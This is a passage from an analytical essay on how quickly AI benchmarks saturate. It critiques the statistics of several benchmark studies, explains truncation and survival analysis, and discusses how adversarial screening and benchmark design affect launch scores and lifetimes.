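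Most benchmarks were not well known, and only about half had results from three or more dates. Among the language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined. A chart of popular benchmarks therefore covers a small and unusual part of the field.

To study how scores rose, Ott and colleagues followed the record score on each benchmark over time. They kept the curves with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks (some benchmarks have several measures). A program then grouped the curves by shape:

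| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Little progress, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

About a third of the curves thus look like quick saturation. But Ott and colleagues used no human baselines, because most benchmarks don't have one. They measured each improvement as a share of the total rise from the first result to the last:

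$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{previous record}}{\text{last record} - \text{first result}}$$

If the first system scores 20% on a benchmark, the next scores 38%, and a few more creep up to 40% before researchers lose interest, the jump from 20% to 38% counts as 90% of all progress. The curve therefore has an early plateau, even if people score 95% on the benchmark. Ott and colleagues name three possible causes of a plateau: the benchmark has reached its ceiling, the available techniques have stopped improving, or researchers have stopped trying. The 378 curves therefore can't all be counted as solved benchmarks.

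They write that many new language benchmarks had quickly approached saturation "in recent years", but they cite earlier work for this. Their three shapes can't confirm the claim because they describe how each curve rose, not whether newer benchmarks flattened sooner than older ones.

The data fit separate leaps better than a steady speed-up. Work on image classification began to grow quickly around 2013, and Ott and colleagues note that this was one of the first areas where deep learning excelled. In language processing, improvements were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language models may have improved sharply in those years while the benchmarks still left room for higher scores. For computer vision as a whole, they found patterns too varied to describe simply.

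Even with this large collection, the analysis of curves leaves out quickly solved benchmarks. If the second system to attempt a benchmark gets nearly everything right, the benchmark may never have the five successive records it needs to be included. The number of benchmarks in the database starts to rise only in 2013, so it can't supply the forgotten tasks of the 1990s, the period that matters most here. The data also end in mid-2022, before most of today's language models were released.

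### Sixty language benchmarks at one moment

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks from the current era in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They started with benchmarks from major AI developers' reports on their models, then added widely cited ones and some chosen for variety. They call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models and these models score near its ceiling.

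Their saturation index compares the spread of the top five scores with the statistical noise in those scores. If $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ the fifth-best and $n$ the number of test questions, the index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

An index near 1 means the top five models are practically tied, and an index near 0 means the benchmark still separates them clearly. For example, if a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 90%, the noise term is about 4 points, $R$ is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78. If the fifth-best model scores 84% instead, the index falls to 0.05.

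Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if it scores 0.7 or more. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks met this threshold, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

The exact count of 29 depends heavily on the square root of $n$ in the formula. The usual formula for statistical noise would use $n$ itself, but Akhtar and colleagues took the root because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and even tiny differences between models on these would otherwise count as clear. With $n$ in place of its root, the index in the 92%-and-90% example drops from 0.78 to practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this change on the real data, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore much more reliable than the claim that nearly half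 are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If the best model scores 22% and the fifth-best 20% on 10,000 questions, the index is 0.89, higher than if they scored 92% and 90%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer to call such a case "stagnation", since the scores of better models may well spread out again. But they can rarely distinguish stagnation from saturation with their data, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be ones that current models fail in similar ways.

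Age made surprisingly little difference. Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were highly saturated. Among those over 60 months old, the share was 54.5%. The trend is not statistically significant, and with 60 benchmarks in three age groups, a gap of this size amounts to only two or three benchmarks in a group of twenty. Akhtar and colleagues nonetheless treat age as one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, along with the number of questions, because it held up in a statistical model that included other properties. (The link with the number of questions is partly built into the index, since more questions mean less noise.)

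### What a snapshot can say about speed

Akhtar and colleagues checked each benchmark only once, so a saturated benchmark's age is only an upper limit on how long it took to saturate. That limit is useful for young benchmarks, since one that is already saturated at 15 months old took at most 15 months. It is almost no help in estimating how long old benchmarks lasted, because a saturated 70-month-old benchmark may have taken 10 months or 69.

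The similar shares may still be a sign that young benchmarks are saturating faster. Old benchmarks have had at least three more years to saturate. If benchmarks had always saturated at the same speed, one might expect the old group's share to be much higher, but it is only slightly higher.

I don't think this inference is safe, because of how benchmarks entered the sample.

Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports between January 2022 and November 2025, and all benchmarks needed a reasonably current leaderboard. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a test on which every leading model gets the same score. Old benchmarks that saturated quickly are therefore likely to be missing, which would lower the share of saturated benchmarks in the old group. This sample is much more careful than the one the charts use, but it is also selected by fame.

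Akhtar and colleagues tested whether better-known benchmarks are more saturated. After controlling for benchmark age, they found no significant association between their saturation index and either citations or the number of appearances in developers' reports. This is mildly reassuring, but nearly all of their benchmarks were already well known, so they mostly compared well-known benchmarks with even better-known ones.

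If someone had calculated the index for the same benchmarks every few months since their release, the results would settle the question. They would show when each benchmark first passed 0.7, so old benchmarks could be compared with new ones at the same age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that future studies follow leaderboards over time in this way.

### Robot manipulation

Robotics offers a test outside language, using actual benchmark lifetimes. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) analysed four simulated benchmarks in which robot arms do tasks such as stacking bowls or putting an apple in a drawer. It combined 395,092 trials by 44 control systems, called policies, released between December 2022 and October 2026.

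They call a benchmark saturated when the best policy should succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. This threshold is fixed and doesn't use a human baseline. It is also fairly generous, since the harder half of RoboTwin 2.0, which randomises the scenes, counted as saturated in October 2026, when the best average score on it was 76%.

| Benchmark | Released | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|
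| LIBERO | June 2023 | at most 12 months |
| SimplerEnv, Google Robot tasks | May 2024 | 7 months |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX tasks | May 2024 | 21 months |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | June 2025 | saturated at release |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | June 2025 | 16 months |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | about 14 months (forecast) |

These times are short, but they show no clear downward trend. The two parts of SimplerEnv came out together, but their times differ by 14 months, and the times for the two parts of RoboTwin 2.0 differ by 16. Because times vary this much within a single release, the trend could rise or fall depending on which part is plotted.

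The lack of a trend is striking because robot policies have recently improved much faster than before. Yang and colleagues rate policies and tasks on one scale, much as the ECI does with models and benchmarks, but they use Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The best policy's rating rose by about 70 points a year before June 2026 and has risen by about 730 a year since then. In October it was 2078, which was 172 points below the median RoboDojo task's rating of 2250. Closing that gap would take about three months at the new pace and two and a half years at the old one.

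New benchmarks have become harder at the same time, by about 370 points a year on average. RoboDojo's median task is 1,226 points above LIBERO's, so the same policy's odds of success are about 1,200 times lower. Progress is much faster, but the gap to close is also much larger, so RoboDojo's forecast lifetime falls in the same range as those of earlier benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues expect RoboDojo to saturate around September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to January 2028, but they assume that a pace observed over only a few months will continue. They also left out the newest general-purpose models because no results for individual tasks were available. One of these, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65% on RoboDojo in November 2026, against 42% for the best policy they included, so the benchmark may saturate well before September 2027.

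## How do unsolved benchmarks change the trend?

RoboDojo was still unsolved when Yang and colleagues compared the robot benchmarks, so they had to forecast how long it would last. Most comparisons leave out unsolved benchmarks, because there is no time to human level to include in an average until an AI system reaches the chosen threshold. But leaving them out makes recent benchmarks look short-lived, even if benchmarks are not being solved any faster.

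### Right truncation

Suppose someone in 2026 collects all the benchmarks that AI systems have solved. A benchmark from 2023 can be in the collection only if it was solved within three years, while one from 2016 could have taken ten.

Statisticians call this right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) explains it with data on people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in the data whose symptoms began on 20 March must have died less than 16 days later, and anyone whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died less than 5 days later. People who fell ill later therefore seem to have died faster on average, even if the disease took just as long to kill them.

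The effect on benchmarks can be large. Imagine that a benchmark's lifetime is always equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or any other whole number of years up to 10, whenever it comes out. The true average is then 5.5 years for every release year. Someone who counts only the benchmarks solved by 2026 gets these results:

| Release year | Lifetimes that can appear | Share of benchmarks counted | Observed average |
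|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1–10 years | 100% | 5.5 years |
| 2020 | 1–6 years | 60% | 3.5 years |
| 2023 | 1–3 years | 30% | 2 years |
| 2025 | 1 year | 10% | 1 year |

The observed average falls by more than 80% in nine years, although nothing about the benchmarks or the AI systems has changed. Repeating the count later is one way to notice the mistake. By 2030, the average would rise from 2 years to 4 for 2023 releases, and from 1 year to 3 for 2025 releases.

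The growth in the number of new benchmarks also affects the average lifetime of the solved ones. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points out that truncation is worse while an epidemic is growing exponentially, because more of the cases are recent. In the example, if the same number of benchmarks came out every year from 2016 to 2025, the solved ones would have an average lifetime of 4 years. If the number doubled every year, the average would be 2 years.

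Correcting for truncation can change real estimates a lot. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates the average time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms at 3.49 days without the correction and 4.69 days with it, based on 65 early cases. A larger set of cases from almost three weeks later gave a corrected average of 4.84 days.

But Seaman and colleagues show that no correction can work out from finished cases alone how many cases last longer than the observation period. If the solved benchmarks from 2023 lasted 1, 2 and 3 years in equal numbers, they might be all the benchmarks from that year or only 30% of them. Epidemiologists often don't know who is infected, but benchmark researchers can look up the unsolved benchmarks, since these usually have a public release date.

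Some popular lists leave out unsolved benchmarks. Killed by LLM, for example, documents benchmarks that language models have largely solved since 2018 (described in UMBC Center for AI, *Benchmarks that have been killed by LLM based systems*, 2025). It is a useful catalogue, but an average benchmark lifetime calculated from it would be too short, especially for recent years.

The 2021 saturation chart has the same weakness, since AI systems had reached human level on all six of its benchmarks. When it appeared in April 2021, SQuAD 1.1 was 58 months old, GLUE a little over three years and SQuAD 2.0 about 34 months. None of them could have shown a lifetime like MNIST's 18 years. Some benchmarks from about the same time did last longer. HellaSwag, from 2019, may have taken about four years, and Akhtar and colleagues still counted ARC-AGI, whose first version also dates from 2019, as unsaturated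 in 2026. (Their entry for ARC-AGI also cites a 2025 paper, so it may not refer to the original puzzles alone.)

Truncation doesn't explain everything about this chart, however. AI systems reached human level on SQuAD 2.0 within nine months, about a quarter of the time available. GLUE and SQuAD 1.1 took between a third and a half of theirs. In the example with lifetimes of 1 to 10 years, solved benchmarks took a little more than half of the available time on average. The three real benchmarks were therefore solved somewhat sooner than truncation alone would suggest, but three famous benchmarks are weak evidence.

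A different omission, leaving out unpublished benchmarks, makes recent lifetimes look too long. Creators may never publish a benchmark that models can already solve during its development, so its lifetime of zero goes unrecorded. In the Epoch AI podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said that many tasks from the early phase of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark he was developing, had already become saturated. Nobody knows how many benchmarks go unpublished for this reason, but the number is probably higher when AI is improving quickly.

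### Unfinished curves

Contextual AI partly avoided the problem in 2023 by including BIG-Bench Hard's unfinished curve in its chart, so readers can see that one benchmark was still unsolved. But a curve that starts steeply can look as if it's about to cross the human line, which makes it easy to treat the benchmark as nearly solved.

Suppose the best model scores 20% when a benchmark comes out, humans score 95%, and AI systems take three years to match humans. If capability rises at a constant pace along the S-curve that Ho and colleagues use, the best score after 18 months is 69%, which is 65% of the way from 20% to human level in half the time. A straight line through those two scores would reach human level after 2.3 years instead of 3. That is too early because scores rise more slowly near the top.

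Recent benchmarks are more likely to have unfinished curves, so this mistake also tends to make saturation seem to speed up. The solution is to count a benchmark with an unfinished curve as having lasted at least this long, without guessing when it will saturate.

### Counting the benchmarks that are still open

If a benchmark is still unsolved after three years, its lifetime is more than three years. Statisticians call such data right-censored, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is a standard way to use it. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) faced a similar problem in *Too much information* when they measured how long a program took to solve logic problems, because some runs took too long to wait for.

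The estimate works out the share of benchmarks that remain open after $t$ years:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is an age at which AI systems solved at least one benchmark, $d_i$ is the number they solved at that age, and $n_i$ is the number still unsolved and under observation just before it. Each factor is the share of those $n_i$ benchmarks that remained unsolved after age $t_i$.

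In a hypothetical set of five benchmarks, AI systems solved one after 1 year and two after 2 years, and the other two are still unsolved after 3 years.

| Age | Open just before | Solved | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 2 years | 4 | 2 | 80% × 2/4 = 40% |
| 3 years | 2 | 0 | 40% |

The three solved benchmarks lasted 1.67 years on average. During their first three years, all five stayed open for an average of 2.2 years, which is the sum of the shares open during each year (100%, 80% and 40%, or 1 + 0.8 + 0.4). Medical researchers call this average the restricted mean survival time. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* explains that the restriction avoids extrapolating beyond the last observation. The average full lifetime must be longer than 2.2 years because two benchmarks are still open, but how much longer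 is unknown.

Here, averaging 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 gives the same result. The Kaplan–Meier estimate becomes useful when the open benchmarks have different ages. Suppose one of the two open benchmarks is only 18 months old. It counts among the five at the one-year mark, but it hasn't reached the two-year mark, where only three benchmarks remain. AI systems solved two of those three, which reduces the estimated share still open from 80% to 27%. The three-year average is then about 2.1 years. Leaving out the young benchmark would give 2.0, and counting it as solved at 18 months would give 1.9.

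To test whether benchmarks now saturate faster, one can compare this average for old and new benchmarks over the same window. In the example with lifetimes of 1 to 10 years, the three-year average is 2.7 years for 2016, 2020 and 2023 releases, so the false trend disappears. Benchmarks from 2025 are too young for a three-year window, but one can still compare the share solved within a year, which is 10% for every release year in the example.

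This method assumes, perhaps wrongly, that benchmarks researchers stop testing would have lasted about as long as others of the same age. The sparse results in Ott and colleagues' collection suggest that many benchmarks do stop being tested. A benchmark last tested in 2022 should count as unsolved only up to 2022, since today's models might solve it easily. The estimated lifetimes will be too long if researchers tend to abandon benchmarks shortly before models would solve them, and too short if they tend to abandon those on which progress has stalled.

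Scores on a faulty benchmark can stay below a threshold for years because of the benchmark's errors. For example, Akhtar and colleagues mention that OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.

Nobody seems to have published a survival analysis of benchmark lifetimes, although it would need only the benchmarks' release dates, the dates when models passed the threshold and, for unsolved benchmarks, the date of the last test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses some of these data. It fits growth curves to the best scores on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025 and shows that they passed 90% at different times. But a comparison of release years would be very noisy with so few benchmarks.

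### Fifty-two benchmarks from three developers

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) counted unsolved benchmarks as well as solved ones. They collected the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models, with results up to August 2025, and called a benchmark saturated once a model had scored at least 80%. They found that 27 were saturated and 25 weren't. Of the 25 unsaturated benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. The only older ones were ActivityNet and EgoSchema, which both test video understanding.

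They took this as a sign of rapid saturation and wrote that models had already surpassed "nearly all benchmarks released prior to 2025". Their own figures don't quite support this. Combining the percentages with the release years in their list gives the following numbers:

| Release year | Benchmarks | Past 80% | Not past 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
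| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 15 |

Models had passed 80% on 24 of the 34 benchmarks from before 2025, or 71%, and on only half of those from 2024.

The larger problem is that new benchmarks have had less time. By the end of August 2025, benchmarks from that year were about four months old on average, and those from 2024 about 14 months. Suppose that models always pass 80% on half of the remaining benchmarks every 14 months, and that this rate has never changed. One would then expect about 15 unsaturated benchmarks from 2025, 8 from 2024 and 2 from earlier years, almost exactly what Deveci and Ataman found. (The 14 months come from the 2024 figure, but the other two weren't used to choose the rate.)

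This doesn't prove that the rate was constant, because the counts, like Akhtar and colleagues' snapshot, don't show how long the older benchmarks took to saturate. A speed-up is possible, but the counts aren't evidence of one. In a 2026 summary of the paper, also titled *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci writes that benchmarks are reaching saturation "at an unprecedented rate". Supporting that claim would require the dates on which models passed 80%.

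Developers' choices probably also contribute to the pattern. Deveci and Ataman observed that developers tend to use a benchmark less, or drop it, once their models do well on it. They then need harder benchmarks to show that their next models are better. A benchmark released in 2025 that was already easy therefore had little chance of entering the sample, while ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles meant to be impossible for current models, was included. This raises the share of unsolved benchmarks among the new ones.

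When developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark, this affects the data on old benchmarks in two ways. First, old benchmarks that were solved quickly are likely to be missing, as in Akhtar and colleagues' sample, which would make any estimate of old lifetimes too long. GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD aren't among the 52, presumably because they were no longer interesting by the time these developers released the models in the study. Second, if a developer's last reported score on a benchmark was 78%, the benchmark counts as unsaturated as long as nobody reports a new result, even if later models could easily pass 80%. That may have happened with ActivityNet or EgoSchema, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

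The sample could also be missing old benchmarks that are still hard. Deveci and Ataman left out more than 200 benchmarks they found in other developers' reports and in research papers. If companies prefer to report tests their models do well on, some of these may be old, unsolved and unpopular.

If half of the remaining benchmarks pass 80% every 14 months, a typical benchmark doesn't last long, but it's easy to exaggerate how short the lifetimes are. The host of the Epoch AI podcast said that most benchmarks seem to last only months, and very good ones perhaps a year or two. Truncation can create that impression, because among benchmarks less than a year old, only those that models solved within months have a known lifetime. Half of the 2024 benchmarks in Deveci and Ataman's data were still below 80% in August 2025, when they were between 8 and 20 months old. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch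 AI's benchmarking team, pointed out in the same episode that GPQA, from late 2023, had taken about two years to saturate properly.

Deveci and Ataman expected models to pass many of the 25 remaining benchmarks within one or two years. Models have clearly passed some of them or come close. Epoch AI's podcast *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reported in May that many classic reasoning benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding had saturated. Its host also described FrontierMath as approaching saturation. FrontierMath was almost certainly among the 25, since GPT-5 scored only 25% on it in August 2025. But the paper's text names only ActivityNet and EgoSchema, and nobody appears to have published a follow-up covering all 25.

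Such a follow-up would be a fairly good test of whether saturation has sped up. At the constant rate, models should have passed 80% on 12 or 13 of the 25 benchmarks by the end of October 2026. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 8 to 17, so convincing evidence of a speed-up would require about 18.

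## Are newer benchmarks built closer to what models can already do?

Models could reach human level on new benchmarks sooner than they did on older ones even if AI progress hasn't sped up. The time this takes is the gap between model and human scores at release divided by the pace at which models improve, so it also shrinks when benchmark makers choose tasks closer to what models can already do. Makers have good reasons to choose tasks just beyond current models' abilities, and they can test those models to check the difficulty. There is much less evidence on whether the gap at release has shrunk over the years.

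### Why makers aim just beyond current models

A test can't show which model is better if every model passes it or every model fails it. When Meta AI launched Dynabench in 2020, it warned that a new benchmark will quickly become outdated if it is too easy, and that everyone will fail it if it is too hard.

On the S-curve from Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a given difference in capability changes scores most near 50%. For example, if a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and two models' capabilities are 5 points apart, the stronger model scores 62% when the weaker one scores 50%, which is an easy difference to detect. The stronger model scores only 98.8% when the weaker one scores 98%, and 3.3% when the weaker one scores 2%.

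Esposito and Zhang use the same idea in a formal model of how benchmarks lose their value. They write the power of a question to separate the best models as

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

where $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the capability of the frontier, and $\phi$ is a curve with a single peak at zero. The last term, $z$, runs from 0 to 1 and covers leaks into training data and deliberate training for the test. A question is therefore most useful when its difficulty matches the frontier and no model has seen it before.

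A benchmark on which the best model already scores 50% won't last as long as one that starts near zero, so makers who want their benchmarks to last aim for a lower starting score. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) recommend launching benchmarks on which frontier models score between 0.1% and 10%, and consider a benchmark dead if the top model starts at 80%.

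### Filtering out what models can do

One way to hit such a target is adversarial filtering, in which benchmark makers use a model to find and replace the easy parts of a test. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used it to build *HellaSwag* after a model came close to human accuracy on their earlier benchmark, SWAG, within months. SWAG shows a model a video caption and four possible continuations, one real and three machine-written. People scored 88% and the models of early 2018 scored less than 60%, but BERT then passed 86%.

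Zellers and colleagues found that BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. It still scored 74.8% when they gave it only the four endings, without the caption, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending.

To build HellaSwag, researchers had a better language model write many wrong endings. They trained BERT on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, then replaced the generated endings that BERT easily spotted in the rest. They repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. Finally, people read the results and threw out wrong endings that seemed realistic.

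This last step made the questions fair to humans, but it also made them easier for BERT. On the video captions, it raised the human score from 60% to 94% and BERT's from 25.5% to 51.7%. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes how-to articles, BERT scored 47.3% at launch and people scored 95.6%, while random guessing would score 25%.

HellaSwag's filtering seems to have made its gap at release larger than SWAG's. If the two benchmarks have the same slope, the gap was about twice as large, because the log-odds of the human score and the starting score differ by 3.2 on HellaSwag and 1.6 on SWAG. That fits their lifetimes, since HellaSwag may have lasted longer, about four years.

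*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) relied on people to find the models' weaknesses. A paid writer received a short passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but would be misclassified by the model. The writer saw the model's answer after each try and had up to five tries, or ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties.

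The test set contains only examples that people confirmed the model got wrong. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and had writers try to fool it. Fooling the model became harder, and confirmed errors fell from 18% of the examples in the first round to 8% in the second.

BERT, the target of the first round, scored 0% on that round's test set by design. The best model at launch, trained on examples from all three rounds, scored 55.1% on the full benchmark, where guessing gets about 33%.

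### Screening tasks and questions

BIG-Bench Hard used a simpler selection method, keeping whole tasks on which earlier models had scored below people. Each decision to keep or drop a task depended on many answers, so a few that were wrong by chance would rarely have changed it.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from dozens of academic subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each question on leading models before submission and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The remaining questions went to graduate-level reviewers for feedback and then to organisers and experts for approval. Models scored poorly when the benchmark launched and were usually confident in their wrong answers. Their low scores partly reflect the screening, since questions that models could answer had little chance of being included.

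The screening can also be automatic. *AutoBencher* (2024) treats benchmark creation as a search for questions that are difficult for existing models, cover important topics, and reveal new differences between models.

### When the same model tries again

Keeping only the questions that a model got wrong can make the benchmark look harder for that model than it is, because some of the wrong answers were bad luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. The benchmark's makers run it once, throw out the 500 or so questions it got right, and publish the rest. The model scored 0% on the published questions during screening, but the same model, unchanged, will score about 50% if someone runs it again.

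In general, if the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, its expected score on the questions that survive one screening is

$$\text{rerun score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

The result depends on how consistent the model is. In each of these invented pools of 1,000 questions, the model's average score before screening is 50%:

| How the model does on the pool | Kept after one screening | Rerun score | Kept after two screenings | Rerun score |
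|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time on every question | 500 | 50% | 250 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time on half, 10% on the rest | 500 | 18% | 410 | 11% |
| Always right on half, always wrong on the rest | 500 | 0% | 500 | 0% |

Real screening comes closest to the first row when the makers run a single model once, its answers vary from run to run, and most questions are near the limit of its ability. Multiple choice adds to the problem, because a model that guesses among four options will get about a quarter of the surviving questions right next time. Screening is closer to the last row when the model lacks the knowledge a question needs. Running several models, or one model several times, also helps remove questions that would otherwise survive by luck.

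A different model can also score much higher than the one used to select the questions, even if it is no better. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 imagines that makers keep only the 30% of questions that a frontier model misses, so that model scores 0%. If models' errors were independent, a new model of about the same quality would score 70%. Shash42 adds that real errors are not independent, because some questions are harder for every current model.

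Adversarial NLI allows a rough check of whether models' errors are independent. In its second and third rounds, each attempt by a writer was tested on a model drawn at random from a set that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Writers got the wrong answer they wanted in about 17% of attempts. If errors were independent, the models should score around 83% on the examples that were kept. Nie and colleagues measured 19% and 20%, so the errors were mostly shared. However, writers who deliberately look for weaknesses probably find more consistent errors than a single pass over ordinary questions would.

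A change of model made a much bigger difference in the first round. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, scored 47.6% on the examples on which BERT scored 0%, after training on the same two older datasets. On an ordinary test of the same skill, RoBERTa scored 90.8% against BERT's 86.7%. Guessing would account for some of the 47.6%, but a chart that started at BERT's 0% would still show a much larger improvement than the ordinary test did.

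Published launch scores can overstate how long a benchmark will last. Suppose the second pool from the table becomes a benchmark with a human baseline of 90%, a slope of 0.1 and a pace of 14 points a year. With a published launch score of 2%, models would appear to need 4.3 years to reach human level. If the model's real score is 18%, they will need only 2.7 years. On the unscreened pool, where the model scored 50%, they would have needed 1.6 years.

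Screening therefore makes a benchmark last longer, but not as long as its launch score suggests. This can explain why people are so often surprised by how fast scores rise in the first months. Screening alone can't explain why models would reach human level faster on new benchmarks than on older ones whose makers never screened the questions.

### Has the gap at release shrunk?

Nobody appears to have plotted the gap at release against the release date. For recent years, someone could do this with Epoch AI's estimates of benchmark difficulty, slopes and model capabilities, together with release dates and human baselines.

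The result would still leave out the most important part of the saturation charts, which is how far the best models were from human level when MNIST (1998) and ImageNet (2009) came out. The capability scale has no models from those years. Its difficulty estimates are also unreliable for the newest benchmarks, and they change whenever someone adds new models to the data.

The ADeLe scales avoid this last problem because a question's level on them doesn't depend on how well models answer it. ADeLe is a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A language model rated each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as spatial reasoning or knowledge of a field, using written descriptions of each level. On most of the knowledge scales, level 3 corresponds to high school, level 4 to an undergraduate degree and level 5 to graduate study or beyond.

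One could use these levels to compare the questions in an old benchmark and a new one with the abilities of the best models when each was released. ADeLe has ability scores for 21 models, and they rise steadily on nearly every scale. But the first version of ADeLe contains no question rated above level 5, and the best models have already passed that level. It is therefore least precise for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where measuring the gap would be most useful. It also covers only text and has no scores for Anthropic's Claude models.

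The best available evidence comes from robotics, and it suggests that newer benchmarks are built further from what models can already do. On the simulated benchmarks that Yang, Goh and colleagues compared, difficulty rose roughly 300 rating points a year faster than the best control system improved until June 2026, so the gap at release must have grown during that time. But the study covers only four benchmarks, and since June the best system has improved faster than difficulty has risen.

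Screening doesn't clearly favour a smaller gap either. It removes easy questions, which prevents very small gaps. Very large gaps are rare because someone has to write the questions and know the answers. Better tools for setting difficulty should therefore make gaps more similar in size, but whether the average gap has grown or shrunk depends on how large a gap makers aimed for before they had good models to test their questions on.

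### Aiming far past the frontier

Some benchmark makers now aim well beyond what current models can do. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, recommends a "-200%" mindset, which means making questions so hard that models would have to improve enormously before they scored anything.

Press also co-authored *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which launched in May 2026. It gives a model a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code. Without internet access, the model has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, and the interpreter for the programming language PHP. None of the nine models tested fully solved any task.

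Models that all score 0% can't be ranked, so the makers also reported how many of the individual tests each program passed. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

The benchmark may also be closer to within reach than the 0% suggests, because a task counts as solved only if the model passes every test. The median task has 770 tests. A program with an independent 99.5% chance of passing each test would pass them all only 2% of the time, while one with a 99.9% chance would do so 46% of the time. (Real tests aren't independent, since one bug can break many at once.) A small improvement in reliability could therefore raise the score a great deal. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved the first task about a week after launch.

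MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI and METR released the following month, shows how much a launch score depends on test conditions. Its tasks are very similar, since models again have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

The two benchmarks differ in their budgets as well as their programs. ProgramBench gives a model at most six hours per task, and Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the same model's run on gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks for this task. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect but which would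 count as unsolved under ProgramBench's rule.

So a low launch score can come from a large gap, a strict scoring rule or a small budget. The slope also matters, because going from 1% to 90% takes about 32 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 85 on one as shallow as WeirdML.

Even so, a small gap is unlikely to explain a benchmark's rise from near zero to near 100% within months. At 14 points a year, a gain of 32 points would take more than two years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, both up from 5% or less little more than a year earlier. Unless these benchmarks have exceptionally steep slopes, either the frontier rose faster than 14 points a year or the models improved more on these tests than in general.

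### Can makers keep ahead?

Building a benchmark takes time, and the frontier moves in the meantime. If makers choose their target when they start work and don't adjust it later, then

$$\text{time to human level} = \frac{\text{planned gap}}{\text{pace}} - \text{lead time}$$

where the planned gap is the distance from the frontier to human level at the start of the work, and the lead time is how long the work takes. With a planned gap of 21 points, a pace of 14 points a year and a lead time of six months, the benchmark reaches human level one year after release. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, the frontier needs only nine months to close the planned gap. Six of those months pass before release, so the benchmark lasts three months.

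Doubling the pace of AI progress has cut the benchmark's lifetime to a quarter and halved the gap at release, from 14 points to 7, although the makers aimed just as far ahead as before. So even if someone showed that models score closer to human level on newer benchmarks at release, faster AI progress could be part of the reason.

Models solved many of MirrorCode's early tasks before the benchmark was released. Tom Adamczewski, its lead developer, concluded on Epoch AI's podcast that developers can make a benchmark too easy even when they try to allow for future progress.

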